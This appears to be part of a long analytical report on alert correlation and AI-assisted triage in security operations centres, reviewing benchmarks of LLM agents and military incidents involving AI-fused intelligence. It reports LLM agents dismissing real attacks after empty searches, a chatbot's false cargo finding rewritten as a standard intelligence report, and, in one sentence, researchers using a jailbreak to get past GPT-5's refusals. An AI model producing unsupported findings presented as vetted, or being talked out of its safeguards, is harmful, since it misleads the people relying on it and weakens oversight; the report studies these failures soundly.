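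The system links two alerts when a possible consequence of the earlier attack step is a prerequisite for the later one on the same machine. For example, a scan may reveal that a server runs a vulnerable version of Apache. An attack that exploits this vulnerability may let the attacker run programs on the server, which is a prerequisite for trying to gain administrator rights. The source address can change between steps, and the logic itself sets no limit on the time between them.

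These methods take a lot of expert work, since somebody has to write the conditions for every type of alert and update them as attacks change. *Alert Correlation Algorithms* (Mirheidari, Arshad and Jalili, 2018) also ranks them among the most computationally demanding, because the system has to check each new alert against all the others in the active time window. Practical systems therefore bring back the time limit.

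Reviewers disagree about how well such methods handle new attacks. Maosa and colleagues say that methods linking preconditions to consequences can detect attacks nobody has seen before. Mirheidari and colleagues describe a related approach, which compares alerts with complete attack scenarios written in advance, as completely deficient against new attacks. Both assessments are plausible. Neither approach can place a step that no one has described, but a system that works from preconditions can connect familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, whereas a written scenario fixes the order.

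The chain also breaks when the sensors miss a step. If no sensor reports the attack on Apache, the later attempt to gain administrator rights has no earlier alert to link to. Some systems infer the missing step. The display should distinguish inferred steps from observed ones, or the analyst may mistake an inference for evidence.

False alarms can also be joined to unrelated alerts. Valeur and colleagues write that port scans are so common on the internet that most administrators don't investigate them. Almost any alert about an attack on a public server will therefore have a scan somewhere before it. If 95% of real attacks follow a scan, but so do 90% of false alarms, the scan's likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. The scan is then almost no evidence of a real attack, but joining it to a lone false alarm makes the two look like a two-step intrusion on the screen.

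### Grouping by statistics

A system can also learn from past alerts which types tend to occur together. Suppose a SOC divides its history into 10,000 short windows. Alert type A appears in 200 of them and type B in 100. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in about two windows. If they actually appear together in 40, that is a reason for the system to connect them the next time they do, even if no expert has described the link.

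Mirheidari and colleagues explain that these methods learn relationships between alerts during a training period, and a supervisor then confirms them. They report high error rates outside the narrow settings the designers considered. The 40 shared windows might come from an intruder who always does A before B, or from a backup job that sets off both alerts every Sunday. The counts are the same in either case, and a new kind of attack has no past alerts to count.

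*A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (Silva, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a form of this method. The system removes repeated alerts and looks for the most frequent and the rarest sequences of alert types. One search covers 60 seconds and uses only the alert types, while the other covers 300 seconds and also uses where each alert occurred.

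They tested the system on a staged attack in a small network. The most frequent sequence in one window was unusual network activity, a remote login and a large file upload. This fits the theft they had staged, but a nightly backup in an ordinary office might produce the same sequence. The most frequent pattern also isn't always the important one, since the rarest item in that window was a single alert about a suspicious program.

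### Tracing causes on the machine

A *provenance graph* records the causal links between processes, files and connections on a computer. It is built from operating system logs, which record each time a program starts another program, reads or writes a file, or opens a connection. Suppose a payroll clerk opens an email attachment. The graph might show that the mail program saved the file, the file started a script, and the script contacted an unfamiliar address. An analyst who starts from an alert about that address can follow the links back to the email, then forward to everything else the script touched.

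This works even if only the last step raised an alert. It also works after a delay, since a script that waits nine days before contacting its owner is still linked to the file that started it. Two programs aren't linked merely because they run at the same time.

The method needs detailed logging on every machine it covers, which produces a great deal of data. Devices without the logging software, such as a printer or a visitor's phone, leave gaps in the graph. Tracing an intruder from one computer to another also requires matching the first computer's outgoing connection to the second's incoming one.

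Long-running programs are another difficulty. A browser may load 300 websites in a day and save 40 files. If the log doesn't show which website each file came from, the graph has to include all 12,000 possible links. An analyst tracing one malicious file will then reach 300 websites, 299 of them irrelevant. Designers can remove links that look unimportant, but they risk removing the relevant one.

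### Graphs of shared evidence

Large vendors such as Microsoft also use graphs to group alerts, but these graphs show what the alerts have in common and don't necessarily show what caused what. Each alert is linked to the users, machines, files and addresses it names. If one alert names a laptop and an account, a second names the same account and a file server, and a third names that server and a malicious file, a simple system will treat all three as one incident, because the second alert connects the other two even though they share nothing directly.

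Such chains can follow an intruder across products that record different things, but they can also connect nearly everything. A maintenance program that logs in to all 2,000 of a company's machines under one account will link alerts from all of them. Maosa and colleagues illustrate their event graph with five network records, in which four machines contact the same server on port 53. Computers use that port to look up the addresses of websites, and most machines in an office share one lookup server, so this match is weak evidence that the records belong to the same incident. Maosa and colleagues also note that graph methods tend to produce many false positives.

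A designer can ignore anything that appears in too many alerts, let links expire, or require alerts to share two things instead of one. Ignoring the maintenance account would remove the giant incident but also hide an intruder who has stolen that account.

### Ranking the groups

After grouping the alerts, the system has to decide which groups an analyst sees first. Valeur and colleagues rank each group by what it threatens. Their inventory scores every service for secrecy, integrity and availability. A public website may score low for secrecy because anyone can read it, but high for integrity because the company doesn't want strangers to change it. The inventory can also record that the mail server depends on another service, so that an attack on that service counts as a threat to email. Administrators enter all these values by hand.

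Silva and colleagues' system assigns a higher severity when more of its detectors raise the alarm. One detector checks packets against rules for known attacks. The others use a summary of each network connection called a *flow*, which records features such as timing and number of packets. A classifier assigns each flow to a type of attack or to normal traffic, and an anomaly detector flags unusual flows.

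In the staged attack, a disguised program opened a connection that let the attacker control an employee's computer. One rule flagged the connection because it carried non-web traffic on a port normally used for websites. The classifier and the anomaly detector both labelled the flow normal, and the alert got a severity of 6. When the attacker then scanned the network from that computer, all three components raised alerts, some with a severity of 15. An analyst working down from the highest severity would have seen the scan before the connection that made it possible.

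Agreement is also a doubtful measure of danger because the classifier and the anomaly detector work from the same flow records, so they probably share some blind spots. The system raises no alert when only the anomaly detector fires. This suppresses many false alarms, but it can also hide attacks that no rule or classifier covers, which are the ones SOCs mainly use anomaly detectors to find.

### How an LLM agent investigates

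An *LLM agent* is a large language model that chooses and runs searches or other tools in steps until it reaches an answer. In a SOC, it can do some of the investigation that follows an alert. Software gives the model the alert, some instructions and a list of permitted searches. The model writes a hypothesis and a query, the software runs the query on the SIEM and returns the results, and the model uses them to write the next query. This continues until the model writes a verdict or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

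For the laptop that ran an unfamiliar program at 2:14 a.m., after six wrong passwords and a right one, the agent might start from the hypothesis that somebody guessed the password. It searches the SIEM for the account's logins over the past month and finds only the office and one home address, neither of which matches tonight's login. It then checks what started the program and finds a remote session. Finally, it looks for other machines that have contacted the same outside address and finds two. It concludes that the break-in affects three machines and recommends disconnecting them.

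The other two machines may never have raised an alert, so rules that group existing alerts could not have added them. An agent, however, can look for evidence beyond those alerts. It can also read free text, such as a help desk note that the employee is travelling.

Each step can go wrong in ways that don't show in the final account. If a query misspells a field name, the SIEM may return nothing, and the agent may conclude that no other machine contacted the address. A search that matches 9,000 records may return only the first 100. An agent that first suspects a software update may check the update schedule, find one for that night and stop investigating. A second run on the same alert may take a different path and reach a different verdict. Finding out whether the verdicts are accurate enough to use requires testing the agent on cases with known answers.

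### What the operator no longer sees

All these methods shorten the list by removing or hiding information. When Valeur and colleagues' system merges a series of attacks by one attacker on one machine, it mostly keeps the fields on which the alerts agree and leaves the rest blank. If the attacker tried ten services, the merged alert lists none of them. Like Valdes and Skinner's system, it keeps links to the original alerts, so an analyst can still look up the details, but she has little reason to do so unless the summary looks wrong.

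The check for failed attacks removes far more alerts from view. On the Linux bait machine, it set aside 180,229. If it were wrong about one in a thousand, roughly 180 of those alerts would concern attacks that had succeeded.

Methods based on prerequisites tend to discard alerts that don't connect to any others. The thesis on the correlation toolkit conjectures that connected alerts are more likely to be true, in which case most discarded alerts would be false alarms. Valeur and colleagues object that this assumes real attacks trigger more than one alert, which they say nobody had shown. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may trigger only one.

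Silva and colleagues' summaries keep only the most frequent and the rarest sequences. In busy periods, a sequence has to appear in up to 5% of the windows to count as frequent, so one that appears in 3% could be missing from both lists. The individual alerts remain available elsewhere in the system, but someone reading only the summary would not know that this sequence had occurred.

An LLM agent has no fixed rule for what to leave out. Its verdict may omit the explanations it rejected, the searches that returned nothing and the records it never received. If the verdict doesn't mention a payroll server, for example, an analyst who reads only the verdict can't tell whether the agent found the server clean or never checked it.

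## Does the fused picture help operators?

A fused picture could help an analyst work faster, make fewer mistakes or understand more of what is happening on the network. It can do one of these without the others. If she closes each alert in two minutes instead of twenty because she accepts the system's verdict, she is faster, exactly as accurate as the system, and possibly less aware of the network than before. Most published tests measure whether a program ranks or judges alerts correctly without an analyst involved. Context helped the programs in several of these tests, but there is much less evidence on whether it helps the people who use them.

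### The number of alerts

The best-measured figures come from a single SOC. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Yang and colleagues, analyses 115 million of its network alerts from four years. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and knew of 11 successful attacks in that time. At five minutes per alert, even 24,000 alerts would fill 250 eight-hour shifts a day. No SOC has that many people, so most alerts get a glance, an automatic decision or nothing.

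Few of these alerts were mistakes by the detector. Most came from failed attacks or benign triggers. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a benign trigger as a case where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. A nightly backup, for example, can look like data theft. A better rule won't help much, because the analyst has to know that the company runs a backup at that hour.

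Published false alarm rates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate approaching 99% and, a few lines later, industry reports of 40–45%. The 99% comes from a 2022 USENIX Security paper by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, which surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. It reflects practitioners' perceptions rather than a count of alarms. A SOC that counts benign triggers as false alarms will also report a far higher rate than one that counts only detector errors.

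If missing context causes most of the unnecessary work, a system that supplies context ought to help.

### Does more context improve the ranking?

In *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) tested this idea using Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. They used two recordings of staged attacks, called Cadets and Theia, from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the Cadets attack, an intruder breaks into a web server, downloads malicious programs and makes the machine unstable by trying to inject code into its remote login service.

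They translated each level into information that a program can use:

- For perception, a detector called Captain raises alerts. Each alert names the process or file involved and the kind of suspicious action.
- For comprehension, a second program, Kairos, rebuilds the provenance graph of what led up to the alert and splits it into smaller graphs. Each small graph is one possible explanation of the alert.
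- For projection, Kairos does the same with a record that continues for 10 to 100 minutes after the alert.

A trained model then ranks the alerts. It estimates the probability that each small graph is malicious, and it treats an alert as malicious if at least one of its graphs is. If an alert has three graphs with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and all three count fully, the alert's probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.71. The model adjusts this figure using details of the alert itself.

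For comparison, Karunasingha and colleagues also ranked the alerts by two simple measures of how unusual the activity was. One scores the whole stretch of suspicious activity around the alert, and the other takes the most unusual single graph. For each ranking, the table shows Recall@5, which is the share of attack alerts in the top five, and mean positive rank, which is the average position of the attack alerts, where lower is better.

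| Recording | Activity included | Whole-stretch score | Highest graph score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | Up to the alert | 29%, rank 17.6 | 14%, rank 18.0 | 43%, rank 13.6 |
| Cadets | Plus 60 minutes | 0%, rank 36.1 | 14%, rank 20.0 | 43%, rank 12.6 |
| Theia | Up to the alert | 0%, rank 166.8 | 0%, rank 95.0 | 75%, rank 22.0 |
| Theia | Plus 40 minutes | 0%, rank 163.0 | 0%, rank 176.8 | 50%, rank 8.5 |

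The paper's main claim is that, at the comprehension level, the model raised Recall@5 by up to 29 percentage points on Cadets and 75 on Theia, and improved the mean rank by 25% and 87%. Those gains are over the weaker of the two simple scores. Against the stronger one, the gains on Cadets fall to 14 points and 23%, while those on Theia are still 75 points and 77%. There were also very few attack alerts. Cadets had seven, so 14 points is one alert, and the percentages for Theia imply that it had four.

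Adding later activity had mixed effects. On Theia, 40 more minutes of activity improved the mean rank of the four attack alerts from 22 to 8.5 but lowered Recall@5 from 75% to 50%. Before the addition, the four ranks added up to 88 and three were in the top five, so the fourth must have been between 76th and 82nd. With the added activity, an analyst who had time to review the top 20 alerts would find all four attack alerts instead of three, but one who had time for only the top five would find two instead of three.

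When Karunasingha and colleagues extended the period from 10 to 100 minutes, the results didn't reliably improve either, but rose and fell without a steady trend. On Cadets, alerts that already ranked high barely changed position, while lower-ranked ones moved sharply up or down. The researchers conclude that richer awareness doesn't necessarily lead to better validation, and they suggest adding context only to alerts that remain doubtful without it.

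That conclusion is sensible, but the experiment supports less than the paper's title suggests. Captain's alerts are unranked, so the experiment did not score perception and cannot show how much comprehension adds to it. The model and the two simple scores use the same graphs, so the difference in their results mostly reflects the training. "Projection" here means activity that actually happened later. A SOC would have to wait 40 minutes for it while the intruder carried on, or predict it, which the experiment did not attempt. On Theia, the test also excluded alerts from outside the known attack period, and a working SOC doesn't know when that period is.

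The experiment also involved no analysts, so it did not measure anyone's situational awareness, although a better list may well help the person who reads it.

### How many attacks do LLM agents miss?

An LLM agent does more than rank alerts. It also gathers evidence and decides whether to close them. A false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, but if the agent closes an alert about a real attack, an analyst may never review it. An overall accuracy score counts these two errors equally, so when nearly all alerts are harmless, a system that dismissed every alert would score well despite missing every attack.

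Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH, in which the agent starts with one alert and searches a live SIEM for everything else. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company and chose 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to attacks. They compared their own system, AIDA, with five common ways of organising an LLM's work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

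| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own answer | 115 | 65 |
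| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its answer | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | Separates investigation, challenge and final decision | 7 | 12 |

The five common approaches missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest one did best, even though the others used more computing time. Self-review was particularly harmful. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

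Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 99% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong ten minutes. Four of the five approaches also found less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody is likely to check a dismissal.

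AIDA addresses these weaknesses. One agent, the Strategist, gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, and it must record an empty search as a gap in the evidence. A second agent checks the evidence for contradictions or missing facts without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. A third, the Judge, decides or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

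The debate between the agents seems to matter less than the searching. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts. All 31 were harmless alerts that the Strategist had marked for escalation, so the Judge was right every time but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone missed four attacks and raised five false alarms. The full system also missed four attacks but raised one false alarm, and it used more than five times as much computing.

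AIDA's score is hard to take at face value because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed all the others would have beaten AIDA without any AI, missing five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody could have picked those rules without already knowing which alerts were attacks, and the filter might be useless on another network, but its result shows how uniform the attacks were. Nearly all the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website for weaknesses. The other five came from later or different activity (three scans for other services and two attempts to gain administrator rights), and AIDA missed four of them. A SOC would probably care more about the attempts to gain administrator rights than about another web scan.

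Results from a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, are somewhat reassuring. AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. However, both scenarios come from the same family of simulated companies, and AIDA's designers had tuned its instructions on 170 other alerts from the first scenario.

### When the evidence comes with the alert

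Results look much better when the agent doesn't have to find the right data. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gave models an alert and a file of the network traffic around it, and asked whether the alert was real. Its test set, SIABench, has 135 of these alerts, 55 of them from real attacks.

| Model | Attacks missed (of 55) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
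| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested in SIABench, were newer than the GPT-4.1 in ALERT-BENCH, and both have since been succeeded by newer models. The models are only part of the difference between the two tests. In SIABench, somebody had already selected the relevant traffic and cut it to about 10,000 packets, whereas deciding where to look is a large part of the work in a SOC.

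The proportion of real alerts matters too, and in SIABench it was 41%. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks. At the same error rates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would catch nearly all ten but raise about 870 false alarms, so only about 1% of the alerts it escalated would be real. GPT-5 did better, with no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but a model with a true false alarm rate of 3% would do the same about one time in eleven. At that rate, the SOC would get about 300 false alarms a day.

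Jajodia and colleagues also tested 11 models on complete investigations. They took 25 cases from training sites for security analysts, with 229 questions such as whether anyone had scanned the network and which files the attacker had downloaded. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions in a case correctly, GPT-5 answered 81%, and GPT-4o, an older model, answered 58%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 5.

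Even with the best model, about two-thirds of these reports would therefore contain at least one wrong or missing answer, and nothing would show an analyst which answer it was. An early error can cause later ones. If a model fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic, it can't answer the later questions about what the PDF did. The models also got some help from the list of questions, which they wouldn't have in a real incident.

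A smaller practical problem was that GPT-5 refused some of the work as a violation of its usage policy. Jajodia and colleagues got around the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. A SOC that relied on the model for urgent cases would need a better solution.

### What gathering evidence adds

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, isolated the effect of context more directly than the other tests. They invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and gave it to four small models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. In the baseline condition, each model saw only the alert and a short statistical overview of the logs before giving its verdict. In the other condition, each model could first choose from prepared searches, write its own query and search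 the text logs for keywords.

Each of the four models judged two half-hour periods on a web server, one during an attack and one without. Each model judged each period 100 times per condition, for a total of 400 verdicts per period in each condition.

| Period | Condition | "Malicious" | "Benign" | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Overview only | 0 | 136 | 264 |
| Attack | With searches | 370 | 7 | 23 |
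| No attack | Overview only | 0 | 177 | 223 |
| No attack | With searches | 2 | 226 | 172 |

With the overview alone, no model ever recognised the attack. With the searches, they recognised it 93% of the time and called it benign in fewer than 2% of runs. (Eilertsen and colleagues write that without the searches all the models called the attack benign, but by their own counts the usual answer was "uncertain". The difference matters, since an uncertain alert would go to an analyst.)

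This is strong evidence that a model needs the logs as well as the alert. But we cannot infer much from it about how often such a system would be right in practice, because the 800 verdicts with searches cover only two half-hours of activity. Repeating a case 100 times tests whether a model gives the same answer each time, not how it would handle other attacks. The attack tested was also fairly conspicuous, with 286 failed logins to a single account.

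GPT-5-mini caught the attack in all 100 runs, but it also labeled the harmless period "uncertain" in all 100. It would get a perfect score on an evaluation that counts only wrong verdicts, but a SOC using it this way would still have to send every alert to a person.

### Does it save time?

CORTEX is closer to practice in one respect, because it used data from working SOCs. Wei and colleagues, some of whom work for the security vendor Fluency Security, divided triage among several agents. One chooses the type of investigation, others collect evidence from company systems, and another writes the verdict. According to the published prompts, the agents ran on gpt-5-mini.

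They report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools and 29.8% for a model without tools. They don't report how many attacks any of the systems missed. They compute the false-positive rate on "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", but an alert that a system wrongly labels non-actionable is a missed attack, not a false positive. They may have meant actionable predictions, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

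The other score, F1, combines the share of flagged alerts that are real with the share of real alerts that the system catches. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX scored 0.78 and the single agent scored 0.66. A system with an F1 of 0.78 could miss none of these alerts or as many as 36% of them.

Some of CORTEX's verdicts come from fixed rules. In the published instructions for suspicious scripts, an alert needs action only if the script is malicious and the user is an administrator. By that rule, a malicious script on a payroll clerk's laptop would need no action, unless another part of the system escalated it. The test counts a verdict as correct when it matches the outcome the SOC recorded, so dismissing this alert would count as correct if the SOC's analysts applied a similar rule.

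CORTEX was also slower, taking a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent. AIDA averaged about 13 seconds. These are computing times, and several copies of a system can run at once, so they are weak evidence of whether analysts save time. That depends on how many alerts still reach a person and how long that person needs for each.

A rough estimate for AIDA is encouraging. AIDA raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless alerts. In a SOC with 24,000 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, that would be about 280 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take roughly three shifts, compared with 250 for reviewing every alert. At AIDA's reported cost of 11 cents per alert, the computing would cost about $2,600 a day. But the estimate assumes that the error rate from a simulated company holds elsewhere and that nobody rechecks the dismissed alerts, so the saving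 depends on the system rarely dismissing an attack. Tsegai and colleagues leave the effect on analysts' review time to future work.

### Studies with people

Some evidence about people who share a picture comes from command centres and cockpits. In 2005, Gonzales and colleagues at the RAND Corporation analysed more than 12,000 sorties flown by F-15 pilots in American training exercises in the 1990s. Some pilots could share what they saw only by talking over the radio. Others had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft the rest of the group has detected. Pilots with the link shot down about two and a half times as many opponents per aircraft lost.

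That is a large effect on an important outcome, and it came from trained pilots doing their own job. A pilot in a dogfight has seconds to act and gets information by radio one sentence at a time, so he can gain a lot from a shared display. An analyst with a searchable log and twenty minutes may gain less. The kill ratio also combines speed, accuracy and understanding, so it doesn't show whether the pilots understood the battle better or just received the right target sooner.

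The available field evidence from SOCs describes how analysts use AI more than what they gain from it. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to an LLM over ten months. Conversations were short, and the analysts mostly asked it to explain things, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve their writing. They rarely asked it to decide whether something was an attack, and instead used it to understand evidence they had already found. This use is the most likely to improve an analyst's own understanding, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these analysts understood more, worked faster or made fewer mistakes than they would have without the model.

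Research outside security gives a reason to measure whether the fused picture helps operators. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combining people and AI usually helped when the people were better at the task. When the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse, presumably because they overruled it at the wrong times.

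Triage is a decision task, so the finding is a warning for SOCs, although few of the experiments resemble SOC work. It also suggests that the division of work should depend on whether the system or the analysts are better at each kind of alert. A SOC could test this by giving the same past alerts, with known outcomes, to its analysts alone, to the system alone and to analysts who can see the system's verdict. It should count missed attacks and false alarms separately and record how long each decision takes.

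To measure understanding, a study would need a further step. Endsley developed a method for pilots that works for analysts too. The experimenter stops the exercise without warning, blanks the screen and asks questions about the situation. An analyst might have to say which machines the intruder controls, how he got in and what he is likely to try next. If she gave the right verdict but can't answer, she got the verdict from the system. This will do no harm on a routine alert, but it will matter when the system is wrong, or when it goes down halfway through an attack and she has to continue without it.

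Even an analyst with excellent judgement can correct only the mistakes she sees. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people could usually respond to the AI's output on each case, but automated triage closes most alerts before anyone sees them. In the main test, an analyst working behind AIDA would have received 230 alerts and could have spotted all 12 false alarms among them. The seven missed attack alerts would have been among the 1,017 that the system had already closed.

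## How does a fused picture go wrong without an attacker?

A fused picture can be badly wrong even without an attacker. Software or a person can add a conclusion that the feeds don't support. A correction can exist somewhere in the organisation without reaching the picture. The system or its crew can connect good data to the wrong object, or lose the data needed to identify an object. A feed can also stop, partly or completely, without anyone noticing.

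Each of these faults has at least one public case. The evidence ranges from formal naval inquiries to news stories with unnamed sources.

### A fabricated inference: the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their article relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so what follows is the sources' version of events.

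The incident began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's account, a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine it. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

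Forces then prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints an extract from CNN in which two sources describe armed personnel getting ready to board and two describe military planes already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, when they discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found the chatbot's mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

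CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It is also unclear how the chatbot got its data. Hindustan Times says the chatbot combined the two kinds of intelligence, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it both. An analyst who had chosen the inputs could have checked the answer against them, but if the software fetched its own, the analyst may not have known which records it had used.

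We also don't know whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread a real entry in the manifest. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. That may be right, but mistaking an ordinary industrial part for a centrifuge part would have led to the same report.

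The claim deserved suspicion in either case, because such cargoes are extremely rare. Suppose one cargo ship in 100,000 carries components for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot recognises them 99% of the time and wrongly reports them on one harmless ship in 1,000. Its finding then has a likelihood ratio of 990, but only about a 1% chance of being right. Other evidence against this ship would raise that chance, but then the decision to board should have rested on that evidence.

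Rewriting the finding as a standard report added no evidence for it. The format has a likelihood ratio of 1, since the template looks the same whether or not the cargo is nuclear. But to an officer who has read hundreds of such reports, the format suggests that an analyst has weighed the sources in the usual way. The second use of AI therefore probably did as much harm as the first, though it may have introduced no new error. If the answer had been labelled as a chatbot's, somebody might have asked for the manifest sooner.

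Officials caught the mistake by going back to the material behind the report. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has said which checks, if any, the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation. CNN's sources described similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community and, according to The Indian Express, said that no single set of guidelines governs how analysts use these tools. Some intelligence officials said AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

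A SOC could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose an LLM agent investigating the laptop break-in writes that the outside address belongs to a known ransomware gang, though none of its searches showed this. A second tool copies the sentence into the "Attribution" field of the incident template. A manager reads it at 3 a.m. and shuts down the payroll system. To her, the field looks the same as it would if a threat analyst had spent a day on it.

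### A correction that never arrived: the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that more than 120 children died, while Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites the Iranian authorities' count of 175 dead, 168 of them schoolgirls.

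American records listed the building as part of a naval facility, which it had once been. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry. The imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to the New York Times.

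The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, so there may be other notes like the Minab one.

The strike exposed the error. Officials in Washington concluded within hours that the United States was responsible, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report relayed by Fakti.bg. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran, and The Yeshiva World notes that the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. No official investigation has been published, so most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous sources.

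The role of AI is the most disputed part, though American forces certainly had AI tools in the targeting process. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) cites multiple sources who told CNN that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted data to flag possible targets for commanders. Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Maven builds its fused picture from more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited in GZERO Media (2026).

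None of this shows that Maven or Claude put the school on the list. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, people who took part in the investigation told Bloomberg that US Central Command had relied too much on systems such as Maven and had used outdated images and incomplete data. Palantir says that it is not responsible for gaps in the underlying intelligence and that there is no evidence its software caused the error.

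These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People let the database entry go out of date, and even flawless software working from it would have identified a naval facility in Minab if the entry still listed one. This kind of error predates AI targeting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the military's databases did not show that the embassy had moved.

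AI may still have contributed by speeding up the process. On Manson's figures, Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If a careful review of one target takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need about 63 eight-hour shifts and 5,000 need more than 300. Manson warns that this speed is eroding the ability to cross-check, and Bloomberg's sources said that the decision to open with a large-scale attack had left less time to finalise the targets. In a slower campaign, even with the same database, somebody might have had time to look and find the school.

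Air Force Times reports that CNN's sources traced the coordinates to outdated material from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that officials had still not said whether a person verified the target. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has confirmed that it took place.

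If reviewers did check the building, they may have checked it against the same old images. Five reviews of one photograph from 2019 would provide evidence only about 2019, even though five review dates would make the file look well tested. A useful check needs a source that doesn't share the database's error. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which might have shown the school because it operated openly. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and added AI checks of its intelligence. How much the new checks help will depend on whether they use sources other than the faulty records.

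An out-of-date inventory can cause the same fault in a SOC. If the payroll team takes over a test server and records the change only in a help desk ticket, the SIEM will keep ranking alerts about the server as unimportant.

### Confused and degraded tracks: Vincennes and Gettysburg

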